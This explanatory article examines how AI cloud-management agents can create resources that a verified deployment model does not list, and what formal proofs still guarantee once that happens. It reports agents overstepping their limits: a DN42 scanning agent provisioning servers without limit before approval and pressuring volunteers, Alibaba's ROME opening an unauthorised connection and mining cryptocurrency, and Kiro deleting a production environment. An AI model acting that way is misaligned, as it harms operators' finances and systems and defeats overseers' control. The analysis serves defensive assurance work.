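# AI agents that create cloud infrastructure a verified deployment model does not list

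## Deployment models, cloud resources and agents that can create them

Organisations that run software in the cloud rent computing from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. They build an application from servers, storage buckets, build pipelines, web addresses, and the permissions that let these work together. Anything that a cloud account can hold and configure is a resource, and a deployment is the set of resources that run an application. Engineers can write a deployment as a fixed list and prove properties of the list, for example that only reviewed code reaches the public. The list then serves as a closed-world specification, a model in which any resource or connection not named is assumed to be absent.

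Providers now also offer AI agents that manage cloud accounts. These agents are language models connected to tools, and they read logs, diagnose problems and issue commands. Some hold credentials that allow them to create resources. When an agent does so, the account may contain an unlisted resource, one that exists in the cloud but not in the deployment model, and the proof covers only the deployment model. How useful the proof remains, and which limits on creation would preserve it, depends first on how a cloud changes.

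### Every change is a call by some identity

An engineer can change a cloud account by clicking through the provider's web portal, typing commands, running a program that uses the provider's software library, or applying a file that declares what should exist. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* that all four methods use the same layer of APIs (application programming interfaces), which are web requests that read, create, update or delete a resource. They compare this layer to the system calls of an operating system. Everything a cloud lets its customers do is done through a sequence of API calls.

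Each call carries the credentials of an identity, which may be a user, a service account (an account for software) or a role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily). The provider checks whether the identity has permission for that action on that resource, then carries out the call or refuses it. This check is ordinarily the same whether a person, a script or a language model composed the request. Apart from the provider's own maintenance, nearly every change to an account therefore results from a call that some identity had permission to make, and an agent can build only what its permissions allow.

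### Infrastructure as code and its three records

Large deployments are too complex to build by hand each time, so many teams use infrastructure as code. They write files that declare the resources they want, and a tool creates and updates those resources from the files. Terraform, the leading tool, had 62% of the market in 2025, according to *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025). The paper distinguishes three representations of the same infrastructure.

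- The declared files, which engineers write, describe what should exist.
- The state file, which Terraform writes when it deploys, records the resources that Terraform manages, with their identifiers and current settings.
- The live cloud is what actually exists. The provider keeps no single file describing it. An engineer has to query resources one at a time, knowing already that they exist, or else scan every type of resource in every region.

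The command `terraform plan` computes the changes needed to make the cloud match the files, and `terraform apply` makes them. Drift is any difference between the declared infrastructure and what exists. If someone changes a setting on a server that Terraform manages, Terraform can detect the change and will restore the old setting at the next update. If someone creates a new server through the web portal, Terraform doesn't detect it, because the server is in neither the files nor the state file.

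People bypassed the declared files long before agents did, usually for good reasons, but agents do it faster and more often. In interviews at a major cloud provider, Yang and colleagues heard of engineers who had done so to repair an outage quickly, try out performance settings, or turn on temporary logging while debugging.

### Models, states, actions and invariants

A deployment model, as used in proofs, is a simplified mathematical description of a deployment, not a language model. A *state* is one complete configuration of the things the model lists: which build the service is running, which builds are approved, and where the endpoint sends its traffic. (Terraform's state file is narrower, a snapshot of the resources Terraform manages.) An *action* is a step from one state to another, such as approving a build, together with a condition on when the step may happen. The *state space* is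 the set of all states the model allows.

An *invariant* is a property that holds at the start and that every permitted action preserves. Write s₀ for the starting state and s → s′ for any step that a permitted action can make. A property I is an invariant when

I(s₀) is true, and whenever I(s) is true and s → s′, I(s′) is true.

It follows by induction that I holds after any number of steps. This method saves work because it requires checking each kind of action only once, instead of tracing the endless possible histories of a deployment. But the proof covers only the actions in the model.

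### A release pipeline with a human reviewer

Take a small company that publishes one web application. The model of its deployment lists seven things:

- a code repository, which holds the source code;
- a build pipeline, which turns a version of the code into a runnable program, a build;
- an artifact bucket, the storage where the pipeline puts finished builds;
- a service, which runs one build at a time;
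- a public endpoint, the web address at which anyone can reach the service;
- a human reviewer;
- a role under which an AI agent works.

The model has four actions. The agent or a developer can *commit* a change to the repository. The pipeline can *build* the committed code and store the result in the bucket under a new name, after which nothing can alter it. The reviewer can permanently *approve* a stored build. The service can *release* a build, which means it switches to running that build, only if the reviewer has approved it.

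The property to prove is the release rule, which requires every public endpoint to serve only builds that a human reviewer approved. The rule holds at the start because the service runs an approved build. Committing and building do not change what the service runs, and approving only adds to the set of approved builds. Releasing changes what the service runs, but only to an approved build. All four actions therefore preserve the rule, so it is an invariant.

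Suppose the bucket holds three builds. Any one of them may be running and any subset of them may be approved, which gives 3 × 2³ = 24 combinations. The rule holds in the 12 where the running build is approved, and no approval or release moves the system from one of those 12 to one of the others.

The argument depends on two features of the model that are easy to overlook. First, stored builds never change. If the pipeline could overwrite a build after the reviewer had approved it, the rule would fail without any new resource. Second, "every public endpoint" refers to exactly one endpoint, because the model lists only one.

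In the company's cloud account, the agent's role has wider permissions than in the model. The developers wanted the agent to be able to test its own work, so an administrator allowed the role to create buckets, pipelines, endpoints and functions (small programs that the provider runs on request, with no server for the customer to manage).

Suppose a business partner reports that the application rejects some of its requests. The agent writes a fix, and the natural way to test it is with a real request from the partner's systems. So the agent packages the unreviewed code into a build in its own workspace, creates a function that contains this build, and creates a public endpoint that forwards requests to the function. Its role permits all of these calls. The new endpoint serves a build that no human has approved, so the release rule no longer holds for the account. The agent has not touched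 the repository, the pipeline, the bucket, the service or the listed endpoint. The service still runs its approved build, and `terraform plan` finds nothing to change. Every step of the proof is still correct, but the proof covers only the listed endpoint and not the one the agent created.

### The agents on offer and the credentials they hold

The agents a company uses and the permissions it gives them determine how realistic it is that an agent will create infrastructure the deployment model does not list. The three large providers all offer agents for cloud management, but their arrangements differ noticeably.

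AWS (2026) made its DevOps Agent, which investigates incidents and carries out operations tasks on request, generally available on 31 March. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reported that the company relaunched it as AWS Ops Agent at its re:Invent conference in December. The default role AWS sets up for the agent has read-only permissions for investigating. Since 25 August, customers have been able to switch on what AWS's *What's new* (2026) calls directed actions, which are operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. Directed actions that create or modify resources are off until the customer enables them.

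The permissions behind directed actions grew quickly. AWS publishes a ready-made policy, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), for the role that the agent uses to make changes. The first version, from June, allowed ten named actions, most of which adjusted existing resources, such as changing a function's configuration or the size of a group of servers. The second version, which AWS issued on 19 August, allows every action on every resource except in nine services that deal with identities, accounts and credentials, where it allows only a few read operations. It therefore allows the agent to create functions, buckets, pipelines and endpoints.

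That policy sets only the maximum permissions, and the agent's actual permissions are much narrower. Takayama (2026) tested the feature in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* and quoted AWS's guide to it. A human operator must approve every write. The agent then receives temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation, and AWS maintains a list of the operations that such credentials may include. In the test, the agent could not add a firewall rule, which the role's policy allowed but the list did not. It did create a network route after Takayama approved it.

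Even with approval, the AWS agent will not delete resources or perform an operation that hands a role to another resource, such as creating a function on Lambda, AWS's service for functions, with an execution role. Every Lambda function needs an execution role, so the agent in the running example would fail at its first call if it worked through directed actions. Whether the agent can create a plain storage bucket, which needs no such role, depends on AWS's list. AWS's *Document history* (2026) records that since 19 November customers have been able to connect an entire AWS Organization, a group of accounts under common management, to the AWS agent.

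Microsoft's counterpart, Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent, is closer to the running example. Microsoft states that the agent can execute any action available through Azure's command-line tool, including creating resources, if its identity has permission. Microsoft blocks all deletions and all commands to Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and keys. The ban on deletion stops the agent from removing something important by mistake, but it also means that if the agent creates a test endpoint, a person has to delete it in the portal.

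The agent has its own identity, and Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes two permission levels for that identity. At the Reader level, the agent can view resources but not change them, and it must ask an administrator to lend it permissions for a single operation. At the Privileged level, it receives contributor roles, which include write access, for the types of resource already present in the groups it manages. If the company's web service ran as a container app, the agent would get the contributor role for container apps, which would normally let it create new container apps as well as change existing ones.

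A separate setting controls whether a human sees the change beforehand. In Review mode, the agent proposes each write to Azure infrastructure and an administrator approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, the agent acts and reports afterwards. Review is the agent's overall default, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous. If a customer chooses the Privileged level and keeps these defaults, the agent can change, and quite possibly create, resources during those plans and tasks without anyone approving the change first. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents.

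According to Microsoft, the deployment agent in Azure Copilot, another of its products, instead writes Terraform files for new workloads. The agent is still in preview, and Microsoft says every action by Copilot's agents requires the user's approval. Resources created from these files are at least listed somewhere from the start.

Google's Gemini Cloud Assist acts under two identities. In a chat, it has exactly the permissions of the person asking, according to Google Cloud's access documentation, and every change needs that person's explicit consent. The audit log then records the action under that person's name. For background work, such as investigating an alert, the assistant uses a dedicated service account, which Google Cloud restricts by default to reading logs and measurements, though an administrator can grant it more permissions.

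The loosest arrangement is a general coding assistant, such as Claude Code or Amazon's Kiro, running on a developer's own machine with whatever cloud credentials the developer configures. AWS warns on its security blog that developers often give these assistants a personal administrator role, a shared development role or even a production role, all designed on the assumption that a human would exercise judgment. The operator approvals and curated list that constrain AWS's own agent do not apply here. An assistant that can run shell commands can also call the provider's APIs directly, bypassing the managed connectors that AWS uses to label calls as coming from an agent. AWS advises assuming that an agent can do anything its permissions allow, and that it can make thousands of calls in seconds. With a typical administrator role, an assistant could create both the function and the public endpoint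 in the running example.

AWS also announced IAM for Agents at re:Invent in December. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reported that it gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials. A separate identity lets an administrator give an assistant fewer rights than the developer who runs it, though someone still has to decide which rights to grant.

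## What a closed-world specification still guarantees after a resource is added

The agent in the running example violated the release rule without changing anything the deployment model lists. The proof did not cover this case because the model treats anything it doesn't list as nonexistent. Database researchers worked out the logic of this assumption in the 1970s, and their work shows which conclusions still hold after resources are added to an account.

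### Closed and open worlds

The closed-world assumption treats every basic fact that does not follow from a database as false. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) introduced it with the example of an airline database that records every flight and the cities it connects. A clerk who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse concludes that the flight does not connect those cities. Under the open-world assumption, a missing entry leaves the question unanswered, as in ordinary mathematical logic.

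A basic fact is a single relation between named things, such as "the pipeline writes to the bucket". Write DB for the contents of the database, DB ⊢ F when the fact F follows from it, and DB ⊬ F when it does not. The closed-world assumption extends the database to

DB ∪ {¬F : F is a basic fact and DB ⊬ F}.

The closed-world and open-world assumptions can give different answers to the same question. Reiter imagines a school with four teachers, a, b, c and d, and a table of who teaches whom, which lists only a and b as teaching student B. If we ask who does not teach B, the closed-world answer is c and d. Under the open-world assumption there is no answer, because c and d may teach B without being listed.

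People accept the closed-world assumption because listing every negative fact is impractical. The seven items in the release pipeline form 42 ordered pairs, and the model links six of them: the agent's role to the repository, the repository to the pipeline, the pipeline to the bucket, the reviewer to the bucket, the bucket to the service, and the service to the endpoint. Without the assumption, engineers would have to record the other 36 links as absent, and an eighth item would add 14 more pairs.

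The closed-world assumption can produce contradictions if the database contains either-or facts. For example, if a database says only that "the service runs on server A or server B", neither half can be proved, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the original statement. Reiter proved that this never happens in consistent databases made of plain facts and if-then rules with a single conclusion, and a deployment list is usually such a database.

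Reiter stated a more serious requirement, that the database's owners must know everything about the domain. He thought most applications met it. An airline comes close, since it decides which flights exist and enters them in the database itself. A deployment model doesn't determine which resources exist in a cloud account, because an API call creates a resource whether or not anyone updates the model.

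In *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Relational Database Theory* (1984), Reiter distinguished three assumptions. Domain closure means nothing exists except the individuals in the database. Unique names means different names refer to different things. The closed-world assumption, in this narrower sense, means no relation holds except those the database implies. A new function in the company's account violates domain closure. If an administrator instead gave the agent's existing role permission to write to the artifact bucket, domain closure would still hold, but the account would contain a relation missing from the model.

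Creation also forces a change in the logic itself. Reiter (1983), in *A Sound and Sometimes Complete Query Evaluation Algorithm for Relational Databases*, wrote the closed-world assumption as a set of "all and only" formulas. For the release pipeline, one of them would be

endpoint(x) ↔ x = e₁,

where e₁ is the listed endpoint. Once the agent creates e₂, this formula is false of the account, and the engineers have to replace it with

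endpoint(x) ↔ x = e₁ ∨ x = e₂.

Reiter considered a similar case, a database of two suppliers, A and B, with neither listed as supplying part p₃. He then added that some supplier, possibly A or B, did supply it. After he rewrote the formulas, it no longer followed that A does not supply p₃. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never cancels an earlier conclusion. Conclusions can be lost here because one premise is a complete list, which has to be revised when something new turns up.

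### A closed core with open surroundings

A cloud template, the file in which engineers declare resources, doesn't quite fit either assumption. It describes its own resources completely, but it often refers to others that are already running and may belong to another team. Cauli, Ortiz and Piterman (2021), in *Closed- and Open-world Reasoning in DL-Lite for Cloud Infrastructure Security*, designed a logic for this mixture. They call a description written in it a core-closed knowledge base, and it has four parts:

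- the configuration of the resources that the template declares;
- the provider's rules for configuring each type of resource;
- whatever facts the engineers have about resources outside the template;
- general vocabulary, for example that a bucket is a kind of storage.

The first two parts form the core. If the configuration does not mention a link to or from a declared resource, the logic assumes that link is false. It makes no such assumption about anything else.

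In their example, a template declares a bucket named "data", which stores its logs in another bucket named "logs". The "logs" bucket is already running, and the template doesn't specify its settings. It must be a bucket, because the provider's rules allow only buckets to store logs. It may or may not have encryption, and it may send its own logs anywhere, including back to itself. It is certain, however, that "data" sends its logs only to "logs" and that no other bucket sends logs to "data".

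Engineers question the model with two operators. MUST φ holds if φ is true in every situation that fits the known facts, and MAY φ holds if φ is true in at least one. A reviewer uses MUST to confirm that a protection is in place and MAY to look for hazards. The query "which buckets may store their own logs?" is

MAY logsStore(x, x),

and it returns "logs" but not "data". If the whole world were open, it would return both buckets, and the warning about "data" would be a false alarm. If the whole world were closed, it would return neither and miss a real uncertainty about "logs". The method is also cheap, since answering such a query takes memory that grows only with the logarithm of the template's size.

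Cauli and colleagues reason that nothing outside the template can send logs to "data" because the bucket does not exist yet, so no running resource can point to it. This is nearly right before deployment. One exception is that an AWS permission policy can refer to resources by a pattern, such as every bucket whose name begins with "da", and so can apply to buckets that do not exist yet.

The premise expires at the moment of deployment. Once the provider has created "data", any identity with the right permissions can create a resource that points to it. Another of the paper's queries shows what this can do. It looks for breaches of the rule that buckets which may store logs must have encryption:

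MUST Bucket(x) ∧ MAY (some y stores its logs in x) ∧ ¬MUST (x has encryption).

The query looks for log stores without confirmed encryption. Before deployment, it returns the bucket "logs" but not "data". The template declares no encryption for either bucket, but nothing in the template can send logs to "data". Now suppose an agent creates a bucket named "debug" and directs its logs to "data", whose access rules allow this. The bucket "data" now matches the query, although its own settings have not changed. Even if someone runs the query again, it will not return "data" until the new link is added to the model.

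The method was designed for reviewing templates before deployment, so this is not an error. Cauli's doctoral thesis, *Pre-deployment Description Logic-based Reasoning for Cloud Infrastructure Security* (2022), has that limit in its title. *Actions over Core-closed Knowledge Bases* (Cauli, Ortiz and Piterman, 2022) goes on to treat creation as a formal action that can add new resources to the closed core. The risk comes from running such a check once and relying on the result for months while agents and people keep changing the account.

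### The guarantee as a conditional

The proof about the release pipeline has the same kind of premises. Written out in full, it establishes this:

- if the account contains no resources except the listed ones,
- and the listed resources keep the settings and links they have in the model,
- and the model describes those resources correctly,
- and nothing changes the deployment except committing, building, approving and releasing,
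- then every public endpoint always serves only builds that a human reviewer approved.

The proof shows that the release rule holds if the four premises are true. Reasoning about the model cannot show that they are true in the company's account. The first premise became false when the agent created its function and endpoint, so the proof no longer establishes whether the release rule holds. The rule would still have held if the agent's endpoint had happened to serve an approved build, but the proof would not have guaranteed it.

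The proof still helps an engineer diagnose a failure after any change to the account. If she finds unapproved code at a public address, at least one of the four premises must be false, so she can look for a resource missing from the list, an altered setting, a mistake in the model, or a way of changing the deployment that the model left out.

### Which properties survive an addition

Engineers might also have proved properties that are more likely than the release rule to still hold after a resource is added. The form of the sentence that states a property is often enough to tell whether it will. In the mildest case, the agent only adds things. If O is the account before the addition and N is the account after it, then everything in O is also in N, and a link holds between two old items in N exactly when it held between them in O. Builds count as items here too.

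If a statement of the form "there are x, y, … such that …" is true in O, it is also true in N, provided that the condition after "such that" contains no further "all" or "some". For example, if "there are an endpoint x and a build y such that x serves y and y has approval" is true in O, then some endpoint e₁ and build b₁ meet the condition there. Both are still in N, and the condition concerns only those two items and the relations between them, which have not changed, so the statement is true in N as well.

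A statement about all items is not guaranteed to stay true, because it may be true of every item in O and false of the one the agent has just added.

This is the easy direction of the Łoś–Tarski preservation theorem, which dates from the 1950s. The theorem belongs to model theory, the branch of logic that studies which sentences are true in which structures.

Paths are similar. A chain of links from one listed resource to another remains after the addition because all its links remain. But "no chain leads from here to there" can become false, because a new resource can connect two old ones that were previously unconnected. Some statements are more general than they look. "There is a bucket that only the listed pipeline writes to" looks like a claim that something exists, but "only" makes it also a claim about everything that might write to the bucket, so one new writer can make it false.

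Four sentences about the release pipeline show the difference.

1. *Some public endpoint serves an approved build.* This stays true after the agent creates its test endpoint, because the listed endpoint still serves the build it served before.
2. *Every public endpoint serves only approved builds.* This is the release rule, and the test endpoint makes it false.
3. *No chain of links carries code from the agent's role to a public endpoint without passing through the listed pipeline.* In the model, the only route runs through the repository, the pipeline, the bucket and the service. The agent's function opens a shorter one, from the role to the function to the new endpoint, so the sentence is now false.
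4. *The listed endpoint serves only builds that the listed pipeline made.* The test endpoint does not affect this sentence, but a different addition can.

The fourth sentence looks safe because it names one listed endpoint and one listed pipeline. Its logical form is

∀b (serves(e₁, b) → made(p₁, b)),

where p₁ is the listed pipeline, and the quantifier ∀b covers every build there will ever be. Suppose the agent finds the company's pipeline slow and creates a second one, with permission to write to the artifact bucket. The second pipeline stores a build there under a new name. The reviewer sees one more build in the usual place and approves it, and the service releases it. The listed endpoint now serves a build from an unlisted pipeline, although nobody has changed the endpoint's configuration.

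The release rule still holds at that endpoint, because the reviewer approved the build. But the approval may mean little if the reviewer read the source code in the repository and assumed that the build came from it, because the second pipeline may have packaged something else.

The second pipeline could do more harm, depending on why stored builds never change. If the bucket blocks overwrites, approved builds are safe from it. But they may have stayed unchanged only because the listed pipeline gives each build a new name. In that case, the second pipeline can replace the contents of an approved build, and the listed endpoint may serve code that nobody approved. The model's description of the bucket would have been accurate only while the listed pipeline was its only writer.

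The preservation argument compares the deployment just before and just after an addition, but an invariant must also hold at every later moment. The first sentence is still true just after a function is created, but if that function has permission to delete endpoints, it could later make the sentence false. A statement of existence is therefore guaranteed only while the new resources don't change or delete the old ones, and whether they can depends on their permissions.

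### Four ways for an account to depart from its model

An unlisted resource makes one premise of the conditional false, but any of the other three can fail even if no resource is added. Engineers need to tell these faults apart because they need different repairs, and a tool that detects one may miss another.

| Fault | Example in the release pipeline | What `terraform plan` shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
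| An unlisted resource | The agent creates a test endpoint | Nothing | Remove the endpoint, or add it to the model and redo the proof |
| A changed listed resource | Someone switches off the bucket's protection against overwriting | A difference, if the files declare that setting | Restore the setting |
| A wrong model of a listed resource | The bucket never had that protection, though the model assumes it | Nothing, since the files and the cloud agree | Correct the model or the bucket, then recheck the proof |
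| An action the model omitted | An emergency command releases a build without checking for approval | A difference only if the files declare which build should run | Withdraw the command, or add it to the model |

The emergency command and the test endpoint both break the release rule, but in different ways. The emergency command moves the deployment from one of the 12 states in which the rule holds to one of the 12 in which it fails. The model already includes all of these states, so engineers can reveal the danger by adding the command as a fifth action, which makes the proof attempt fail. The test endpoint puts the account in a condition that none of the 24 states describes, because no state has a second endpoint. Engineers would have to enlarge the state space before they could express the problem in the model.

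The faults can overlap. Creating a resource is itself an action the model omitted, and the second pipeline in the earlier example was an unlisted resource that also made the description of the bucket wrong.

### What the proof is worth if the agent can falsify a premise

People who agree on all of this may still disagree about whether the company can rely on its proof.

1. The proof establishes a conditional.
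2. A conditional remains true when its "if" part is false.
3. By creating a resource, the agent makes the "if" part false and does nothing else to the argument.
4. So the proof is as valid after the creation as it was before.

The other starts from the reason for wanting a proof.

1. The company wants to know that the release rule will hold whatever the agent does with its credentials.
2. A proof can show this only if its premises hold whatever the agent does.
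3. The agent can falsify one of the premises with calls that its role permits.
4. So the proof gives no assurance about this agent.

Both arguments are sound, and their conclusions are compatible because the first concerns validity and the second concerns assurance. They conflict only when someone calls the deployment "verified" without stating the premises. A customer told that the company has proved that only reviewed code reaches the public will take this as a claim about the company's cloud account, where it may be false, so the second argument should prevail on that point.

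The proof still applies to developers who can commit code but cannot create resources. The company might also point out that its agent has never created an endpoint in a year of work. That would be real evidence of how the agent usually behaves, but a new model or an unusual request could change that behavior.

The best reply to the second argument is to make its third premise false. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, a paper from AWS, distinguish a guarantee, which someone enforces by rejecting whatever violates it, from an assumption, which someone relies on without checking. In the company's proof, "there are no unlisted resources" is an assumption that nobody guarantees. If the cloud's access control refused every call that would create an unlisted resource, it would supply the missing guarantee. The argument would then have two parts:

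- access control ensures that no identity can create an unlisted resource;
- the proof shows that, if no unlisted resource exists and the other three premises hold, the release rule always holds.

Whoever manages permissions therefore has to enforce "no unlisted creation" rather than trust the agent to comply. This is sensible because every call has to pass the provider's permission check.

The obligation can also be much narrower than a ban on creating resources. The release rule requires only that nobody can create another public endpoint and that no unlisted resource or identity can write to the bucket, record an approval or change what the service runs. A private test bucket would do no harm, so the agent could keep most of its freedom, but it would still have to ask a person before opening a public address for the business partner's test.

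However, "No identity can create a public endpoint" is itself a statement about all identities, so a new identity with wider rights would make it false, just as a new endpoint falsified the release rule. The obligation must therefore also cover the creation of identities, or rest on an account-wide rule that applies to resources and identities created later. With that in place, the second argument loses its third premise. The company's assurance then depends on the provider's permission system working properly and on an administrator having written the policy correctly.

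### What 2026 work on verification covers

Broader claims about verifying agents raise the same issue. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on interviews and a workshop with experts, states that formal verification can ensure that an AI agent operates only within approved systems, with guarantees that hold under all possible conditions.

Whether the first claim is true depends on what counts as an approved system. If it means the company's cloud account, the agent in the running example stayed within it, but the release rule still failed. If it means the listed resources, the claim holds only if someone has also proved that the agent cannot create others. A proof about "all possible conditions" covers only those that its model can describe, and this model could not describe a second endpoint.

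Some of the projects that Gekker and colleagues propose would remain more effective than others when an agent can create resources. One project is a verified limit on how much data a network node, process or agent can upload, and its effectiveness depends on what the limit covers. Suppose each machine may upload one gigabyte a day. An agent that creates nine more machines raises the total from one gigabyte to ten, while every machine stays within its limit. A limit on the whole account's combined traffic would prevent this, as long as no new resource could bypass the point that enforces it. Cloud services make that harder to ensure. On AWS, for example, a function can have its own public web address from the provider, and requests to it need not pass through the customer's private network.

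Another proposal would let operators declare that agent A can communicate with agent B but not with agent C, and then verify that the network enforces this. The restriction on C requires that no path exist from A to C, so blocking the direct connection is not enough if A can create a relay that can reach C.

The agenda qualifies its strongest claims by acknowledging that verification cannot eliminate all risks. It presents permission frameworks as a complementary priority and recommends giving agents short-lived identities with rights limited to a single task. Verification and permissions together might well keep an agent within approved systems, but verifying a fixed list alone would not.

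Acar and Goldweber address a different weakness, which is that a valid proof can be about the wrong formula. AWS publishes thousands of safety rules in English, and a program can check a template against a rule only after someone has translated the rule into logic. In their method, a language model proposes several translations, and a solver, a program that decides logical questions, orders them from strictest to most lenient. The search moves through them in that direction, and at each step a language model judges whether the additional cases allowed by the looser formula still satisfy the rule. The search stops before the first step that would allow a violation.

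The method was tested on 64 rules covering 20 types of AWS resource. For 44 rules, all the proposed translations were equivalent. For the other 20, the method always chose a safe formula, whereas picking the most common translation gave a formula that allowed violations in five cases. In a larger study of 152 statements, three of the cases flagged by an automated review turned out to be unsafe choices, and the review may have missed others.

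One example is a rule for API Gateway, AWS's service for publishing web APIs. The rule requires logging for all methods (the kinds of request an API accepts) in a stage, which is a published version of the API. The most natural translation is "every method in the stage has logging", which is trivially true of a stage with no methods. AWS treats a stage with no logging as a violation, so the safe translation also requires at least one method to exist.

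This work covers the first step of verification, getting the formula right, and its formulas concern only a template's own resources. In the API Gateway rule, "every method" means every method listed in the template. If an agent creates an API outside the template, that API's methods are not on the list, so even a perfectly translated rule would still hold for the template while the new API ran without logs.

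## Recorded cases of agents creating infrastructure nobody had listed

The company's test endpoint is an invented example, but agents have also created real infrastructure that their operators did not expect. The published cases are few and their evidence is uneven. They fall into three kinds:

- *Unlimited creation:* the task needs some infrastructure, and the agent creates far more than it needs.
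- *Unrequested creation:* the agent creates or connects something that its task did not call for.
- *Outside creation:* the agent creates or takes over something outside the operator's own accounts, where the operator's permissions and inventories don't apply.

Unlimited creation and unrequested creation are hard to distinguish. For example, the company's developers wanted the agent to test its fixes, but nobody asked it to open a public address.

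### The DN42 scan of May 2026

The most complete record of an agent creating infrastructure without limit comes from DN42, a private network where volunteers practise running internet infrastructure by connecting small servers and using the same routing protocols as internet providers. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a participant's account of what happened, and later reports rely on it.

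On 9 May, a user called JertLinc3522 posted a request on the site that hosts DN42's registry. The user said it was an AI agent whose own user wanted it to join the network and "create an index" of it. The agent asked an administrator to register it, because its instructions stopped it from writing code in repositories. It also gave a deadline of the following week, when the AWS key from its user would expire. Participants told it to read the registration guide and ask its owner for permission.

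*An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post drafted with AI assistance, reports that the agent asked whether it could write to repositories and the operator said yes. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the operator gave the agent full AWS access and a deadline, and the agent decided what equipment the job required. Neither account says that the operator approved particular servers. The operator seems to have approved a goal and given the agent unrestricted access, leaving it to decide how to achieve that goal.

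Later that day the agent submitted a plan to scan the network every hour from five rented m8g.12xlarge servers. AWS specifies 48 virtual processors, 192 GiB of memory and a 22.5 Gbps network connection for each. The plan also included load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, and Lambda functions.

The agent intended to send a total of 100 Gbps to DN42, where most members have connections of between 100 Mbps and 1 Gbps. Members tolerate scans, but Lan Tian explains that people usually announce them beforehand, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable rate. The community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have handled the work.

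No number of servers could have completed the scan as the agent first described it. It proposed to cover an address block called fd00::/8, which contains 2¹²⁰ addresses. One participant estimated that scanning just 2⁶⁴ of them at 100 Gbps would take around a thousand years, and the full block contains

2¹²⁰ / 2⁶⁴ = 2⁵⁶ ≈ 7 × 10¹⁶

portions of that size. The task therefore put no ceiling on the infrastructure. If an agent is trying to finish an impossible job faster, there is always a case for one more server.

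The agent created its servers without waiting for DN42 to accept the plan. It then urged the maintainers to hurry, telling them that the equipment was "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". Several participants tried to waste its money by asking for pointless calculations and sending it to a page of random words, so they may have caused part of the cost.

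After about 24 hours the operator stopped the agent, complaining of credit card charges. An email to the DN42 mailing list then reported an AWS bill of $6,531.30 and asked for donations. The operator later said that AWS had reduced the bill to $1,894. The card charges were apparently the first warning, although nobody has established whether the operator had set up spending alerts. Such alerts work from delayed billing data.

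The operator proposed starting again with a smaller agent, a restricted AWS key and a 100 Mbps limit. DN42 banned the agent and, as InfoQ reports, adopted a rule that only real people can participate.

Outsiders can check little of this. Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, points out that the original request is behind a sign-in and that the email is missing from the public archive. The record therefore consists of one participant's account and the operator's statements. The operator is the only source for the bill and reported it while asking strangers for money. One participant suspected a scam from the start.

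However, the operator later reported the much smaller final amount, which would be odd if they had invented the debt. The sequence of events is believable, but the dollar figures are less reliable.

### One template, several copies

The agent had described five servers, but the operator blamed the bill on repeated deployments of a single template, which had duplicated the servers, load balancers and functions.

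The template was for CloudFormation, AWS's own infrastructure-as-code tool, which creates a group of resources, called a stack, from a template. Applying a revised template to an existing stack updates that stack, but deploying the same template as a new stack creates everything again, unless a fixed name or a quota prevents it. An account can therefore end up with six load balancers from a template that lists one, if the template is deployed as six stacks.

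Prices support the operator's explanation, though only loosely. Vantage's *m8gn.12xlarge* gives a starting price of $3.492 an hour for a closely related server with the same processor count and memory but a faster network connection. At that price, five servers running for a full day would cost

5 × 24 × $3.492 ≈ $419,

about a sixteenth of the reported bill. The remainder could have come from duplicate servers, from the other resources or from network traffic. A DN42 participant who refused to donate spoke of "30 aws servers", which would mean six copies of the original five. But that was a jibe and not a count, and 30 such servers would still have cost only about $2,500 for the day.

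When engineers turn a template into a deployment model, they assume that someone will deploy the template exactly once. This assumption is easy to miss. Anyone with the right permissions can deploy the template again, but a closed-world specification treats its list of resources as complete. If an agent deploys the template twice, the account contains unlisted resources, even though each one matches an entry in a reviewed file.

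CloudFormation's usual drift check does not detect the extra stacks, because it compares each stack only with that stack's own template, and an exact copy passes. They can be found only by counting the stacks in every region of the account. The agent's own description cannot replace that count, since it had mentioned five servers and the agent apparently left the account with more.

Suppose the agent in the running example deploys the release pipeline's template a second time. The account now has two public endpoints, and the proof covers only one. If the copy includes its own bucket, pipeline and service, all with the same approval check, the same argument can be repeated for the copy and the release rule may well still hold. But if an administrator set up the approval check by hand and never added it to the template, the copy would have an endpoint and no check. The copy also needs an initial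 build, and if the template selects the latest one, the copy could publish code that the reviewer has never seen.

DN42's registry also shows the opposite mismatch, a network that was listed but, as far as other participants could tell, did not exist. Another agent had registered it correctly about two months before the scan, but it never appeared in DN42's global routing table. A check that looks only for unlisted resources would not find this.

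### Creation that nobody asked for

Alibaba's training of ROME, an agent model, is a clearer case of unrequested activity than the agent on DN42, which at least needed a server. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the company's researchers, reports that ROME opened an unauthorised outside connection and used training hardware to mine cryptocurrency, neither of which its tasks required. The hardware already existed, so the unlisted item was the connection, which undermines a proof just as an unlisted server does.

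An outage at AWS in December 2025 is harder to classify. According to a commentary in SC Media, an engineer gave Amazon's coding agent Kiro a minor bug to fix in a production system. The agent, which had inherited the engineer's elevated permissions, chose to delete and recreate the environment, and thirteen hours of downtime followed.

Amazon rejected press reports that blamed AI. It attributed the disruption to a misconfigured role and said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. It added that the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. The two accounts differ mostly on blame. In both, the permissions were wrong, and Amazon's explanation does not contradict the report that the agent recreated the environment.

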